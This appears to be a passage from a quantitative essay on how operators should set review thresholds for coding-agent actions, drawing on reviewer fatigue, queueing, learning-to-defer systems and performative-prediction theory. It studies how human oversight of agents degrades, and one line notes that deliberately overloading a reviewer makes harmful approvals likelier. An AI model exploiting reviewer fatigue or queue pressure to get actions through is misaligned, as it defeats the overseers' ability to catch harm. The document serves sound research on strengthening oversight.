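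An ideal reviewer adopts a stricter criterion for rejection as harm becomes rarer. At the best criterion, making it slightly stricter adds as much loss from misses as it removes from wrong rejections. The two changes cancel exactly, so the self-consistent threshold is also the joint optimum.

This example uses the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 from the earlier calculation and counts a wrong rejection as a loss of 10. If the reviewer always uses the best single criterion for the current queue, both thresholds are about 0.047 (leaving out the option of blocking actions without review). The hit rate is about 0.90 at that threshold, compared with 0.95 at a threshold of 0.10, but the operator doesn't need to correct for this fall because the reviewer also makes fewer wrong rejections.

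The best threshold depends on why the hit rate fell. If the reviewer is tired or rushed, the operator should count the lost accuracy as a drawback of adding reviews. The ordinary rule still gives the right answer when a reviewer sensibly demands more evidence because harm has become rarer, as long as the operator uses the new error rates.

The cancellation also holds only if the reviewer weighs errors as the operator does. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker bears the effort of checking and may lose less from a failure than the institution does, so the worker may check less than the institution would want. A person who mainly wants to keep a coding agent moving could have the same incentive when a harmful command would mostly hurt someone else.

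### When practice makes reviewers better

If reviewers become more accurate with volume, the correction changes sign. A person who rarely sees a request may forget what the agent normally does, and regular practice may help them recognise an unusual action. The condition is then

t·h·L = c − (dh/dV)·L·M

An extra review now improves all the others, so the operator should accept some reviews that wouldn't be worthwhile on their own. Suppose h = 0.7 + 0.0001V. The self-consistent threshold is 0.027, which gives 358 reviews a day, while the joint optimum is 0.022, which gives 451. Moving to the joint optimum raises net benefit from 1,937 to 1,952.

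A reviewer's accuracy may rise with volume at first, as it did for readers in the shortest radiology test session, and fall at high volumes. The correction would then lower the threshold where accuracy rises with volume and raise it where accuracy falls, so an operator can't assume that fewer reviews are always better.

### Delay as a second shared cost

Longer queues also keep the agent waiting. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, calculate the average wait with a standard result from queueing theory. If requests arrive at random and one person handles them in turn, the wait is the product of three quantities:

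ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + s²)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy, and s is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The first factor grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

Suppose every review takes exactly one minute of a 480-minute day, so s is zero. At the joint optimum of 195 reviews a day, a request waits an average of 21 seconds before the reviewer starts on it. With the fixed-rate threshold, which leads to 440 reviews a day, the average wait is five and a half minutes. If some reviews take much longer than others, the waits are longer at both volumes.

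The example treats c as a constant 2 units, although c includes delay to the agent. If c rises with volume, each additional review also raises c for every other review, which adds the term V·(dc/dV) to the right-hand side of the condition. This raises the best threshold even if the reviewer's accuracy never changes. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that AI assistance can lengthen waits while reducing the average time spent per task, because errors that escape review occasionally return as long repairs. An operator who estimates c from the average length of a review could miss both effects.

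### Alarms and people as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985) reached the same conclusion about joint design in *Systems with Human Monitors*, which studied cockpits, factories and power-plant control rooms where an automatic alarm prompts a person to examine the situation. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to give the best balance of missed events and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods modelled the alarm and the person together and showed that this threshold isn't best for the pair.

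Sorkin and Woods model the alarm and the person monitoring it as two noisy detectors whose evidence partly overlaps. In their model, the pair's performance depends strongly on how the alarm's threshold interacts with the person's way of monitoring, and they conclude that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the person's workload. In agent review, the risk score serves as the alarm. An operator who tunes the score's threshold on labelled actions, without a reviewer in the loop, follows the practice they criticised.

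The overlap between the reviewer's evidence and the risk score's also matters. *Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* reports an experiment in which a person and an alarm monitored the same, partly different or entirely separate information. The pair became less sensitive as the information overlapped more, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the command text already used to compute the risk score may add less than one who can also check which files the command would affect.

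These results don't mean that a higher threshold is always better. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The alarm had a neutral threshold in one experiment and a lower threshold in another. For each 80 aircraft, the two-level version of the alarm gave 46 alerts and missed ten conflicts at the neutral threshold, compared with 58 alerts and four missed conflicts at the lower one.

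Pilots complied less readily with the alarm that gave more false alerts, but with it they identified conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task. Lowering the threshold made sense here because it removed most of the alarm's misses and added few alerts. Real conflicts were behind 78% of alerts at the neutral threshold and 72% at the lower one. For people approving an agent's actions, real problems are likely to make up a much smaller share of what they review, so the finding may not hold for approval prompts.

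### A hard limit on review time

The simplest way to account for the reviewer is to treat their time as limited. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), proper review requires that the number of items times the time each one needs not exceed the time available. Beyond that limit, reviewers skip some items or give each one less attention, and either way they are less likely to catch an error. As evidence, *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners. After promotions that reduced the hours allotted to each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

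When the reviewer's time has a hard limit, the best threshold is often the one at which the queue just fills that time. Suppose the illustrative reviewer can handle 200 actions a day with a hit rate of 0.9 and approves the rest unread. At the fixed-rate threshold, the reviewer reads 200 of the 440 held actions. If these are a random selection, they contain about 17 harms, and the reviewer stops 15.6 of them. Raising the threshold to 0.048 reduces the queue to 200 actions with 30 expected harms, of which the reviewer stops 27.4. The reviewer stops 76% more harms with the same amount of work because the 200 actions are now those with the highest risk scores instead of a random selection from a longer queue.

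The condition derived above doesn't hold as an equality at such a limit, because the accuracy curve has a corner there. Extra reviews don't make the others less accurate until the limit is reached, but beyond it they reduce accuracy so much that lowering the threshold further isn't worthwhile. An operator who knows the limit can therefore set the threshold without estimating a slope.

### A simulated reviewer of coding-agent actions

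In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applies a softer limit to coding agents. The test set contains 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Turan counted the last two groups, 83 actions in total, as dangerous. Rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100.

Turan first compared thresholds without modelling reviewer errors. The comparison used a penalty of 50 for letting through an action from the worst group, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for sending a safe action to a person. With these penalties, sending almost everything for review gave the lowest overall penalty.

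Turan then added a simulated reviewer who tires. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the reviewer's capacity. Each review after that lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability reaches the minimum at the 65th review.

| Reviewer capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was reviewed |
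|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with about 35 when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. Doubling capacity to 50 raised the best share of actions to review only slightly, but cut the share of dangerous actions that got through by almost half. On these figures, increasing the reviewer's capacity would improve safety more than finding the right threshold.

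As in the time-budget example, a longer queue doesn't by itself reduce the number of dangerous actions stopped. If every action in Turan's queue were dangerous, the formula implies the reviewer would stop about 52 of 80 and about 61 of 125. Reviewing everything is worse because earlier safe actions use up attention the reviewer could have spent on dangerous ones.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data. If reviewers tire this way, it is unsurprising that the best share of actions to review is below 100%, and Turan calls this a modelling result that would have to be tested with real reviewers. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, unlike any real reviewer. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set are dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, where lowering the threshold would add a much larger proportion of safe actions. The labels are also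 contestable, since three language-model personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately with one another about which actions were risky.

In the same simulation, a person who deliberately overloads the reviewer can make them more likely to approve a harmful action. Reviewing fewer routine actions delays this effect.

### Deferring according to workload

Both Turan's simulation and the illustrative example use a single threshold all day. If a reviewer gets tired, a system could do better by sending borderline cases while the reviewer is fresh and only the most valuable ones later. FALCON, the fatigue-aware system that Zhang and colleagues built for image classification, works this way. It belongs to the field of learning to defer, in which AI systems learn which cases to decide themselves and which to pass to a person.

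At each step, FALCON's *state* consists of the current image and the number of cases the person has already handled in the session. It uses this state to decide whether to classify the image itself or pass it to the person, which adds one to the case count. The system earns a point for each correct final answer, whoever gives it, and learns by trial and error to maximize its total points over the session.

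Because later points count too, FALCON can learn to hold back a case the person would probably get right, if sending it would make them less accurate on a more important case afterwards. The last term in the joint-optimum condition accounts for the same effect, but FALCON learns it from experience instead of calculating it from a slope.

A constraint sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases sent to the person. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share falls outside the limits. For instance, to have the AI decide about 40% of cases, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%. FALCON therefore learns how best to use a review volume that someone else has chosen. To find the best volume, an operator would have to compare results at several volumes and add the cost of review.

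Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four image collections against four systems that assume human accuracy is constant. They averaged accuracy over the full range, from sending the person every case to sending none. FALCON scored highest on all four collections, beating the next-best system by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

FALCON's lead over the best competing system depended on how quickly the simulated person tired. On one collection, with every system trained for the fatigue pattern being tested, the lead was 0.8 points when the person stayed accurate throughout, 3.8 points with normal fatigue, and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue, where accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. In the illustrative example, too, accounting for fatigue helps a lot when the accuracy curve is steep but little when it is flat.

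Zhang and colleagues also gave one of the older systems a memory of earlier cases, without training it to value later accuracy. With this memory, the system performed better when the AI handled most cases but worse when the person did, so remembering the workload was not enough when fatigue mattered most.

FALCON's reviewer was simulated even in a test that based its fatigue curve on real radiologists. The radiologists' detection of cancers fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but in the test a program generated the answers, for images of colon tissue. In the simulation, every case is equally tiring and the reviewer recovers only between sessions. The results therefore show that FALCON's method can exploit a known kind of fatigue, but they don't show how much it would help a real person approving an agent's actions.

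#### Tracking a reviewer who changes over time

Mou and colleagues drop the assumption that fatigue follows a particular curve. Their system uses the person's recent right and wrong answers to estimate their current reliability. It gets feedback on whether an answer was right only for cases it sent to the person. If the person starts making more mistakes, the system handles more cases itself.

In one test, Mou and colleagues took accuracy curves from three people who had labelled everyday images. When paired with simulated versions of these people, a standard system that ignored time was 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% accurate. The new system raised this to 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. When Mou and colleagues replayed 200 real answers from each person instead, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest could be due to chance. This is closer to testing with real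 reviewers than FALCON's tests were, but the people had given their answers before the system existed, so its choices could not affect how tired they were.

Most of the improvement came from learning during training how accuracy usually declines. Without feedback on the person's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when accuracy dropped in a way that was absent from the training data.

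The system can also benefit from a reviewer who improves. In a test on abusive tweets with a simulated reviewer who got better with practice, the new system was 93.9% accurate, compared with 93.0% for the standard one. With a reviewer whose accuracy declined steadily, the figures were 92.1% and 90.7%.

In the simulations, the person's accuracy depends only on the time step, not on how many cases they receive. The system therefore only has to compare its own chance of being right about the current case with the person's, and gains nothing by saving the person's attention for later. If accuracy did depend on volume, always acting on the current hit rate would repeat the error of the self-consistent threshold, however quickly the system detected each change. A system that rarely sends cases to the person also can't detect when the person has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an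 occasional case to check.

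## What happens when the threshold is adjusted again and again?

An operator who resets the review threshold every month based on the measured hit rate creates a feedback loop, because the threshold also affects the hit rate. Depending on how the operator chooses each new threshold, the threshold can settle at one value, swing back and forth, or fall until the reviewer sees every action.

Under the *loss rule*, the operator puts the latest hit rate into the fixed-rate formula, which minimises expected loss as currently estimated. Under the *target rule*, the operator lowers the threshold until the amount of harm expected to escape meets a target. If the reviewer has become less accurate, an operator following the loss rule sends fewer actions for review, because each review is worth less, while one following the target rule sends more to make up for the extra misses.

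### The loss rule: minimising expected loss

Write h(t) for the hit rate that a threshold t produces. With wrong rejections costing nothing (B = 0), the loss rule turns the current threshold into the next one as follows:

next t = c / (h(t) · L)

If accuracy falls with volume, a higher threshold shortens the queue and raises the hit rate, which lowers the next threshold. Plotted against the current threshold, the next threshold is therefore a falling curve, which can cross the line where the two are equal only once. There is thus exactly one fixed point, the self-consistent threshold.

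In the illustrative example, the accuracy curve is h = 0.9 − 0.0006V, a harmful action costs 100 and a review costs 2. An operator who starts from the pilot's hit rate of 0.9 sends the reviewer 440 actions a day. As the operator keeps adjusting the threshold, the daily volume changes to 308, 348, 336 and 339, then settles at 338.

#### When the thresholds settle

Whether the sequence settles depends on the *elasticity* of the hit rate with respect to the threshold. This is the percentage by which the hit rate rises when the threshold rises by 1%:

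e = (t/h) · (dh/dt)

Suppose the threshold is 1% above the fixed point and the hit rate is e% above its value there. The next threshold is inversely proportional to the hit rate, so it is e% below the fixed point. Each adjustment therefore reverses the error and multiplies its size by e. Small errors die out if e is below 1 and grow if e is above 1.

The example's accuracy curve, as a function of the threshold t, is h = 0.906 − 0.006/t, so its elasticity is e = 0.006/(th). At the fixed point, th equals c/L, so e is 0.6/c. With c = 2, the elasticity is 0.3, and each adjustment removes 70% of the remaining error.

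If a review instead costs only 0.5 units, one harm costs as much as 200 reviews. The elasticity is then 1.2, and the sequence no longer settles. When the reviewer sees all 990 actions, the hit rate is 0.306, and the rule gives a threshold of 0.0163 and 602 reviews a day. At that volume, the hit rate rises to 0.539, and the rule gives a threshold of 0.0093. This is below the agent's lowest risk score, so all 990 actions go back to the reviewer and the cycle repeats.

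| Adjustment | Reviews per day, c = 2 | Reviews per day, c = 0.5 | Reviews per day, c = 0.5, half steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 990 | 990 |
| 2 | 308 | 602 | 796 |
| 3 | 348 | 990 | 815 |
| 4 | 336 | 602 | 813 |
| 5 | 339 | 990 | 814 |

The reviewer responds to volume the same way every time, but an operator in this cycle would see the hit rate jump between 31% and 54% and might conclude that the reviewer was erratic.

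#### Smaller steps

In the last column of the table, the operator moves only halfway from the current review volume to the one given by the rule, and the swings disappear. In general, if the operator moves a fraction s of the way, each adjustment multiplies a small error by 1 − s(1 + e), so the sequence settles when s is below 2/(1 + e). If the elasticity e is 1.2, any step shorter than 91% of the full one is enough. Averaging the hit rate over several periods has the same effect, because it also makes the operator respond more slowly to the latest figure.

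Smaller steps don't change the fixed point, however, which is a poor choice here. It sends the reviewer 814 actions a day and has a net benefit of about 1,410 units. The joint optimum, a threshold of 0.034 with 280 reviews a day, has a net benefit of about 2,325. An operator who oscillates averages 1,415, slightly more than one who has settled at the fixed point. Ending the swings therefore makes the system more predictable but doesn't increase the net benefit. An operator who sees steady readings may also be less likely to try a much shorter queue.

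#### How likely are lasting swings?

In this example, the thresholds keep swinging only if the accuracy curve is steep and the review cost is within a narrow range, from about 0.31 to 0.6 units. The thresholds settle when the cost is above that range. At lower costs, the rule is to review everything, even at the lowest hit rate.

Gentler curves don't produce endless swings. If the hit rate fell at the pace seen in Norwegian breast screening, the elasticity would reach only about 0.125 before the operator was reviewing every action. With the earlier time-budget curve, the elasticity at c = 2 is 0.65. The volume then goes from 440 to 200, 339, 244 and 303, which looks like an endless swing, but it is slowly settling at 279.

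An elasticity above 1 means, roughly, that a 10% longer queue lowers the hit rate by more than 10%. The reviewer would then stop fewer harmful actions in total, even if the extra actions were as dangerous as the rest. Dividing a fixed amount of time among more actions doesn't lower the hit rate that much on its own, so the reviewer would also have to tire badly or stop reading. Under the loss rule, the threshold seems more likely to move gradually toward a level that is too low than to oscillate permanently.

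### The target rule: reviewing until harm is low enough

Many organisations would find it more natural to set a limit on harm. Suppose the operator wants no more than 22 harmful actions a day to escape, counting both the ones that the reviewer misses and the ones below the threshold. The agent proposes about 46 harmful actions a day, so the reviewer has to stop 24. With a hit rate of h, the queue must contain 24/h of them, and the operator lowers the threshold until it does. Using the exact total of 46.05, the next threshold is

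next t = exp(−(46.05 − 22) / (10h))

A lower hit rate now leads to a lower threshold, which lengthens the queue and lowers the hit rate again. The next threshold rises with the current one, so the two can be equal at more than one value. In the example, they are equal at two values, about 0.044 and 0.0214.

When the threshold is near 0.044, the reviewer sees 218 actions a day and stops 77% of the harmful ones. Each adjustment multiplies a small deviation from this value by the elasticity times ln(1/t), where t is the threshold. This factor is about 0.56, so the deviation shrinks and the threshold returns to 0.044. Near 0.0214, the factor is about 1.7, so small deviations grow, which makes this value a *tipping point*. Thresholds between 0.0214 and 0.044 move back up to 0.044, while thresholds below 0.0214 keep falling.

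Two operators who start with similar review volumes can therefore end up with very different ones. One who starts at 440 reviews a day goes to 429, 412, 388 and 358, and eventually reaches 218. One who starts at 480 goes to 499, 539, 637 and then 990, the maximum. At that volume the hit rate is 0.306 and about 32 harmful actions escape every day. Measured escapes are still well above target, so the rule calls for more reviews even though no more can be added.

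Escapes are lowest at about 325 reviews a day, the volume that would be best if reviews were free. Between 325 and 457, escapes are above that minimum but below the target of 22, so the rule reduces the number of reviews. Above 457, escapes exceed the target, so the rule adds reviews, which increases escapes further.

The target rule can do better than the loss rule if the target is attainable and the starting point is sensible. If reviews cost 2 units, the stable point at 218 reviews has a net benefit of about 1,969, compared with 1,798 for the self-consistent threshold and 1,975 for the joint optimum. This result depends on a lucky choice of target, because the rule doesn't include the cost of reviews.

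#### A target nobody can reach

On this accuracy curve, escapes can't fall below about 21.3 a day. If the operator sets a target of 20, the curves never cross and the threshold keeps falling from any starting point. The table starts with the pilot's hit rate of 0.9.

| Adjustment | Reviews per day | Hit rate | Harmful actions that escape per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.80 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 252 | 0.75 | 21.6 |
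| 3 | 314 | 0.71 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 380 | 0.67 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 472 | 0.62 | 22.1 |
| 6 | 673 | 0.50 | 25.1 |
| 7 | 990 | 0.31 | 32.0 |

The policy seems to work for the first three adjustments. Escapes fall close to the target, which would persuade an operator to continue. The fourth adjustment adds 66 reviews and makes almost no difference to escapes. The damage becomes obvious only after that, when the review volume is already growing quickly.

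Smaller steps don't help under the target rule. Once the threshold passes the tipping point, each step moves it further in the same wrong direction, so smaller steps only delay the outcome. They do stop the swings under the loss rule, because those swings come from each full step overshooting in the opposite direction to the last.

Bad luck can also push a stable system past its tipping point. With a target of 22 and a threshold of 0.044, this would happen if a single measured hit rate fell below 0.626. The true rate there is 0.769, but a day's measurement is based on only about 31 harmful actions. An operator who adjusted the threshold daily, using only that day's results, would measure a rate that low on roughly 3% of days. The system might or might not recover the next day. With a month of data for each adjustment, such a low measurement would be extremely unlikely.

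A limit on review volume stops the runaway adjustments. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk tier and period, and lists pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers among the possible responses. In the example, an operator with a target of 20 escapes and a limit of 325 reviews a day would stop at 21.3 escapes and learn that the target could not be met.

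*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal architecture for controlling AI agents in which the agent's mandate governs the rate of escalation. A flood of requests leads either to a narrower scope for the agent or to a second approver. Narrowing the scope can reduce the number of harmful actions the agent proposes, whereas a second approver adds reviews. If both approvers come from the same busy group, the extra work could lower everyone's accuracy.

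*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) describes a similar tipping point in a mathematical model of how an organisation copes with a stream of familiar interruptions to its plans. The organisation absorbs the interruptions until the backlog reaches a certain size, after which the system amplifies the backlog instead of offsetting it. As in the target rule, quantity alone can cause this shift, even if none of the interruptions is unusual. The model draws on case studies of disasters and doesn't concern the approval of an agent's actions.

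### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study the same kind of loop under the name *performative prediction*, which means prediction that affects the outcome it predicts. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that the borrower is likely to default, the higher rate makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data from borrowers whose behaviour the previous model affected.

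Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of good model. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data gives the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data that result from its own use. In agent review, the self-consistent threshold is performatively stable and the joint optimum is performatively optimal.

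One of their examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that the chance of heads is 70% plus one-fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% then produces heads 74% of the time. Retraining changes the forecast to 74%, which produces heads 74.8% of the time, and further retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the frequency it produces. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, even though heads then comes up only about 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the miscalibration adds.

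#### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges when the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the distribution of the data moves when the model changes by one unit.
- β, the *smoothness*, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the model change.
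- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the best model for given data is sharply defined.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting model. Each time two models are both retrained, the distance between them shrinks to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of these assumptions is dropped, including when ε ≥ γ/β.

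The loss rule has the same structure. In the example, one extra review changes the hit rate by 0.0006, which corresponds to ε. With c = 2, changing the hit rate by one unit would change the recommended volume by 500 reviews, which corresponds to β/γ. The product of these two numbers is 0.3. With c = 0.5, the same change in hit rate would change the recommended volume by 2,000 reviews, and the product is 1.2. These products match the elasticities calculated earlier.

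Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one-half and 1 if it is lower. No forecast is stable, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Such alternation requires a sudden jump in how the data respond to the forecast, as when a reviewer abruptly stops checking.

With limited data, the theory guarantees only that retraining gets close to a stable point. At the illustrative fixed point of 338 reviews a day, the operator would estimate the hit rate from about 35 harmful actions, even if it found out about every one. With daily adjustments, the review volume would then vary by about 40 around the fixed point. The operator could mistake this sampling error for a response to the agent's behaviour.

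#### Converging to the worst choice

Stable and optimal choices are often close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between them, which is small when the data change little with the model and the loss changes little with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case in which the limit is too loose to be useful and the only stable model is the worst one available.

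In a simple version of their case, the model is a number x between −1 and 1 and the data always equal εx. The loss is −βxz + γx²/2, where z is the data value. For fixed data, the best x is βz/γ. Substituting z = εx gives the loss the model really produces:

(γ/2 − εβ) · x²

Zero is a stable choice because x = 0 produces data of 0, for which 0 is the best answer. But if ε is larger than γ/(2β), the bracket is negative and every other value of x has a lower loss than x = 0. Retraining still converges to x = 0 if ε is also below γ/β.

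With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies x by 0.75. Starting from x = 1, the loss is −0.25. On the data from that model, changing x to 0.75 appears to lower the loss to −0.28. But the change also shifts the data, and the actual loss is −0.14. In every later round, the loss again appears to fall but actually rises, moving toward its maximum of zero.

The illustrative review queue is less extreme. At c = 0.5, its self-consistent threshold still has a much higher net benefit than reviewing nothing or everything. The extreme case matters because the process passes the usual test for success, which is that the model stops changing and no retraining on current data can improve it. An operator therefore can't conclude that a threshold is good just because it has stopped moving.

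In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that operators tend to find stable points more easily than optimal ones because checking stability requires only the data that one model produces. To check optimality, the operator has to compare that model with all the others, each on its own data, and so needs to know how the data respond across the whole range of models.

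The basic theory also assumes that the environment has no memory and, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But reviewers may take weeks to form a habit of approving without reading, and longer to lose it. A slow response would reduce the loss rule's swings, much as smaller steps do. It would also make a runaway under the target rule harder to notice, because the hit rate measured soon after a change would be higher than the reviewer's eventual rate.

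### When missed errors return to the queue

Neither rule so far accounts for missed errors that later need repair. If the reviewers have to make those repairs themselves, skipping reviews can lengthen the queue that led them to skip reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo model this loop for people who check AI-written drafts.

Their reviewer weighs the time spent on each draft against the chance of missing an error, using a search curve like Lijo's. Let θ be the cost of an hour of the reviewer's attention, K the loss from an escaped error, and g the rate at which an hour of checking reduces the remaining risk. The reviewer checks a draft only if its risk exceeds

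θ / (gK)

For every draft above this threshold, the reviewer continues until the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold itself.

The cost θ rises with congestion. Bartolucci and Vivo set it equal to the waiting cost that a little more attention per draft would cause. If the team supplies one hour of attention per hour, their formula becomes

θ = F(θ) = w · λ³ · q / (2(1 − λτ)²)

Here w is the cost of an hour of waiting, and λ is the number of drafts that arrive per hour. The attention a draft needs, including later repairs, has mean τ and mean square q. Both τ and q depend on how much the reviewer checks, and therefore on θ, so this is a fixed-point equation in which the cost of attention must be consistent with the congestion that results from it.

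#### A threshold that rises with risk

Bartolucci and Vivo solve the equation for two mixes of drafts, both with an arrival rate of 0.75 an hour. High-risk drafts are more common in the second mix. The table's review times for individual drafts follow from their formula.

| | Safer mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attention, θ | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Review threshold | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Share of time the team is busy | 50% | 62% |
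| Average wait before work starts | 0.75 hours | 1.76 hours |
| Time spent on a draft with a 20% risk | 19 minutes | none |
| Time spent on a draft with a 50% risk | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |

The threshold triples even though no more drafts arrive. Riskier drafts need more checking and cause more repairs, so the team becomes busier and its attention scarcer. After review, a draft with a 50% risk still has a risk of about 11% in the first case and about 33% in the second. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters without fitting them to a workplace, so the size of the shift illustrates the mechanism rather than predicting what would happen in a real team.

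#### More than one equilibrium

The equation can have several solutions. Bartolucci and Vivo report the smallest stable one, which they expect a lightly loaded team to reach. They describe the larger solutions as more congested regimes with higher thresholds. Their model is static, so it doesn't determine how a team would move from one solution to another.

Solved numerically with the same parameters, the equation has one solution for the safer mix and three for the riskier mix, at about 1.3, 2.2 and 6.0. At 6.0, the formula gives a review threshold of 1.5, which no probability can reach, so the reviewer checks nothing. Repairs then keep the team busy about 78% of the time, and the average wait is about 4.7 hours. Checking any one draft would delay so much other work that skipping it still looks right.

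If the reviewer kept updating the cost of attention from the latest congestion, a cost of 2.2 would be a tipping point. A cost just below 2.2 would fall to 1.3 and careful reviewing would resume, while a cost just above it would rise to 6.0. A temporary surge of work could therefore end reviewing altogether, and reviewing might not resume when the surge passed.

Repairs cause this trap. Cutting review saves time at first, which eases congestion. With these parameters, once θ exceeds 1.33, further cuts increase the average attention each draft needs, because the extra repairs take longer than the skipped checks would have. If customers or another team bore all the consequences of missed errors, these repairs would no longer add to the reviewer's queue, but the errors would still do harm.

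Queues can also have two resting points without any repairs. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) models a service in which customers who have waited take longer to serve. If the servers would be overloaded with only these slower customers, the system has one resting point with spare capacity and another with a long queue, where customers arrive as fast as others are served or give up. Approval requests might behave this way if a reviewer who returns to an old request has to reconstruct what the agent was doing.

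### Evidence from people

None of these works documents settling, swings or tipping in people who review an agent's actions. The accuracy curves are assumptions, and the theorems describe what follows from them. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on a different loop, in which people use a model's recommendations and the next model learns from their decisions.

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, compare the quality of a model's recommendations with the quality of the decisions people make after seeing them. Each new model learns from those decisions, so successive models improve if people improve on the recommendations and deteriorate if people make them worse. The process settles where people, on average, do exactly as well as the model. There may be several such points, and decisions may be poor at some of them. A company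 that judges its model only by agreement with its staff can't tell whether successive models are improving or deteriorating.

The researchers tested how people in the loop use a model's suggestions by having 1,408 participants each solve ten knapsack problems. In these problems, a person chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit, so the researchers know the best answer. People improved on the model's suggestion at many levels of model quality. But they sometimes submitted a worse answer than the suggested one, even though the two were fairly easy to compare. Payments for better answers had no detectable effect.

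From these results, Sühr and colleagues estimate that the loop would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. They calculated this figure from separate measurements and assumptions about how well each new model would learn. The experiment supports the idea that people's responses can determine where a loop settles, but it doesn't show people and models reaching that point. It also doesn't include a review queue, rare harmful cases or fatigue from volume.

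Similar loops may soon be part of agent review. Turan's suggested next steps for his own system include adapting thresholds based on what reviewers approve and reject, and having a model propose new rules that someone would re-evaluate before they took effect. He hasn't tested either idea.

A simple version of that idea would follow the loss rule even if the operator never measured a hit rate. Suppose the reviewer never rejects a harmless action, and the system treats each rejection as proof of harm and each approval as proof of safety. An action with a true risk of p would then appear to have a risk of hp. If the system reviews actions whose apparent risk exceeds c/L, the threshold in terms of true risk is c/(hL), as in the loss rule. A tired reviewer would approve more harmful actions, which would make the agent look safer and raise the threshold. More actions would then go ahead without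 review, and the system would have no decisions from which to learn that they had become more dangerous.

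## How can the feedback be measured and reduced?

To correct for the effect of workload, an operator needs to know how the reviewer's accuracy changes with workload. Approval logs aren't enough to work this out, because they record which actions the reviewer approved but not which approvals were mistakes. Measuring the hit rate at one threshold isn't enough either, because it may differ at another.

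Approval logs alone are not enough to explain why approval rates rise. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it over time. Among those who had reviewed more than one agent's code, approval rates rose by 9.4 percentage points for Codex, 9.8 for Copilot and 8.7 for Devin. Such similar rises suggest that the reviewers changed, since three separate products would be unlikely to improve at the same pace. But according to the paper, very few reviewers overlapped closely enough for a controlled comparison, and all three agents may have improved together as the underlying models did. To tell these explanations apart, the operator has to know the correct decision for at least some actions.

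### Test cases with known answers

The most direct method is to slip known harmful requests into the queue and count how many the reviewer stops. The test has to be safe even if the reviewer approves a request, as it was in Anthropic's study of coding testers, which changed only the text of the prompt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests using synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. Replays are probably the most realistic, because an agent really proposed those actions.

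Hit rates and false-rejection rates have to be kept separate. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on code patches, reports both, along with the share of accepted patches that are correct. That share, like the share of rejections that are correct, depends on the base rate of wrong patches. With a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-rejection rate of 0.05, the share of accepted patches that are correct would rise from 96% to 99.8% if the base rate fell from one in six to one in 100, even though the reviewer had not improved.

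The number of test cases depends on the difference the operator wants to detect. For hit rates h₁ and h₂ in two conditions, a standard approximation for the number of harmful test cases in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

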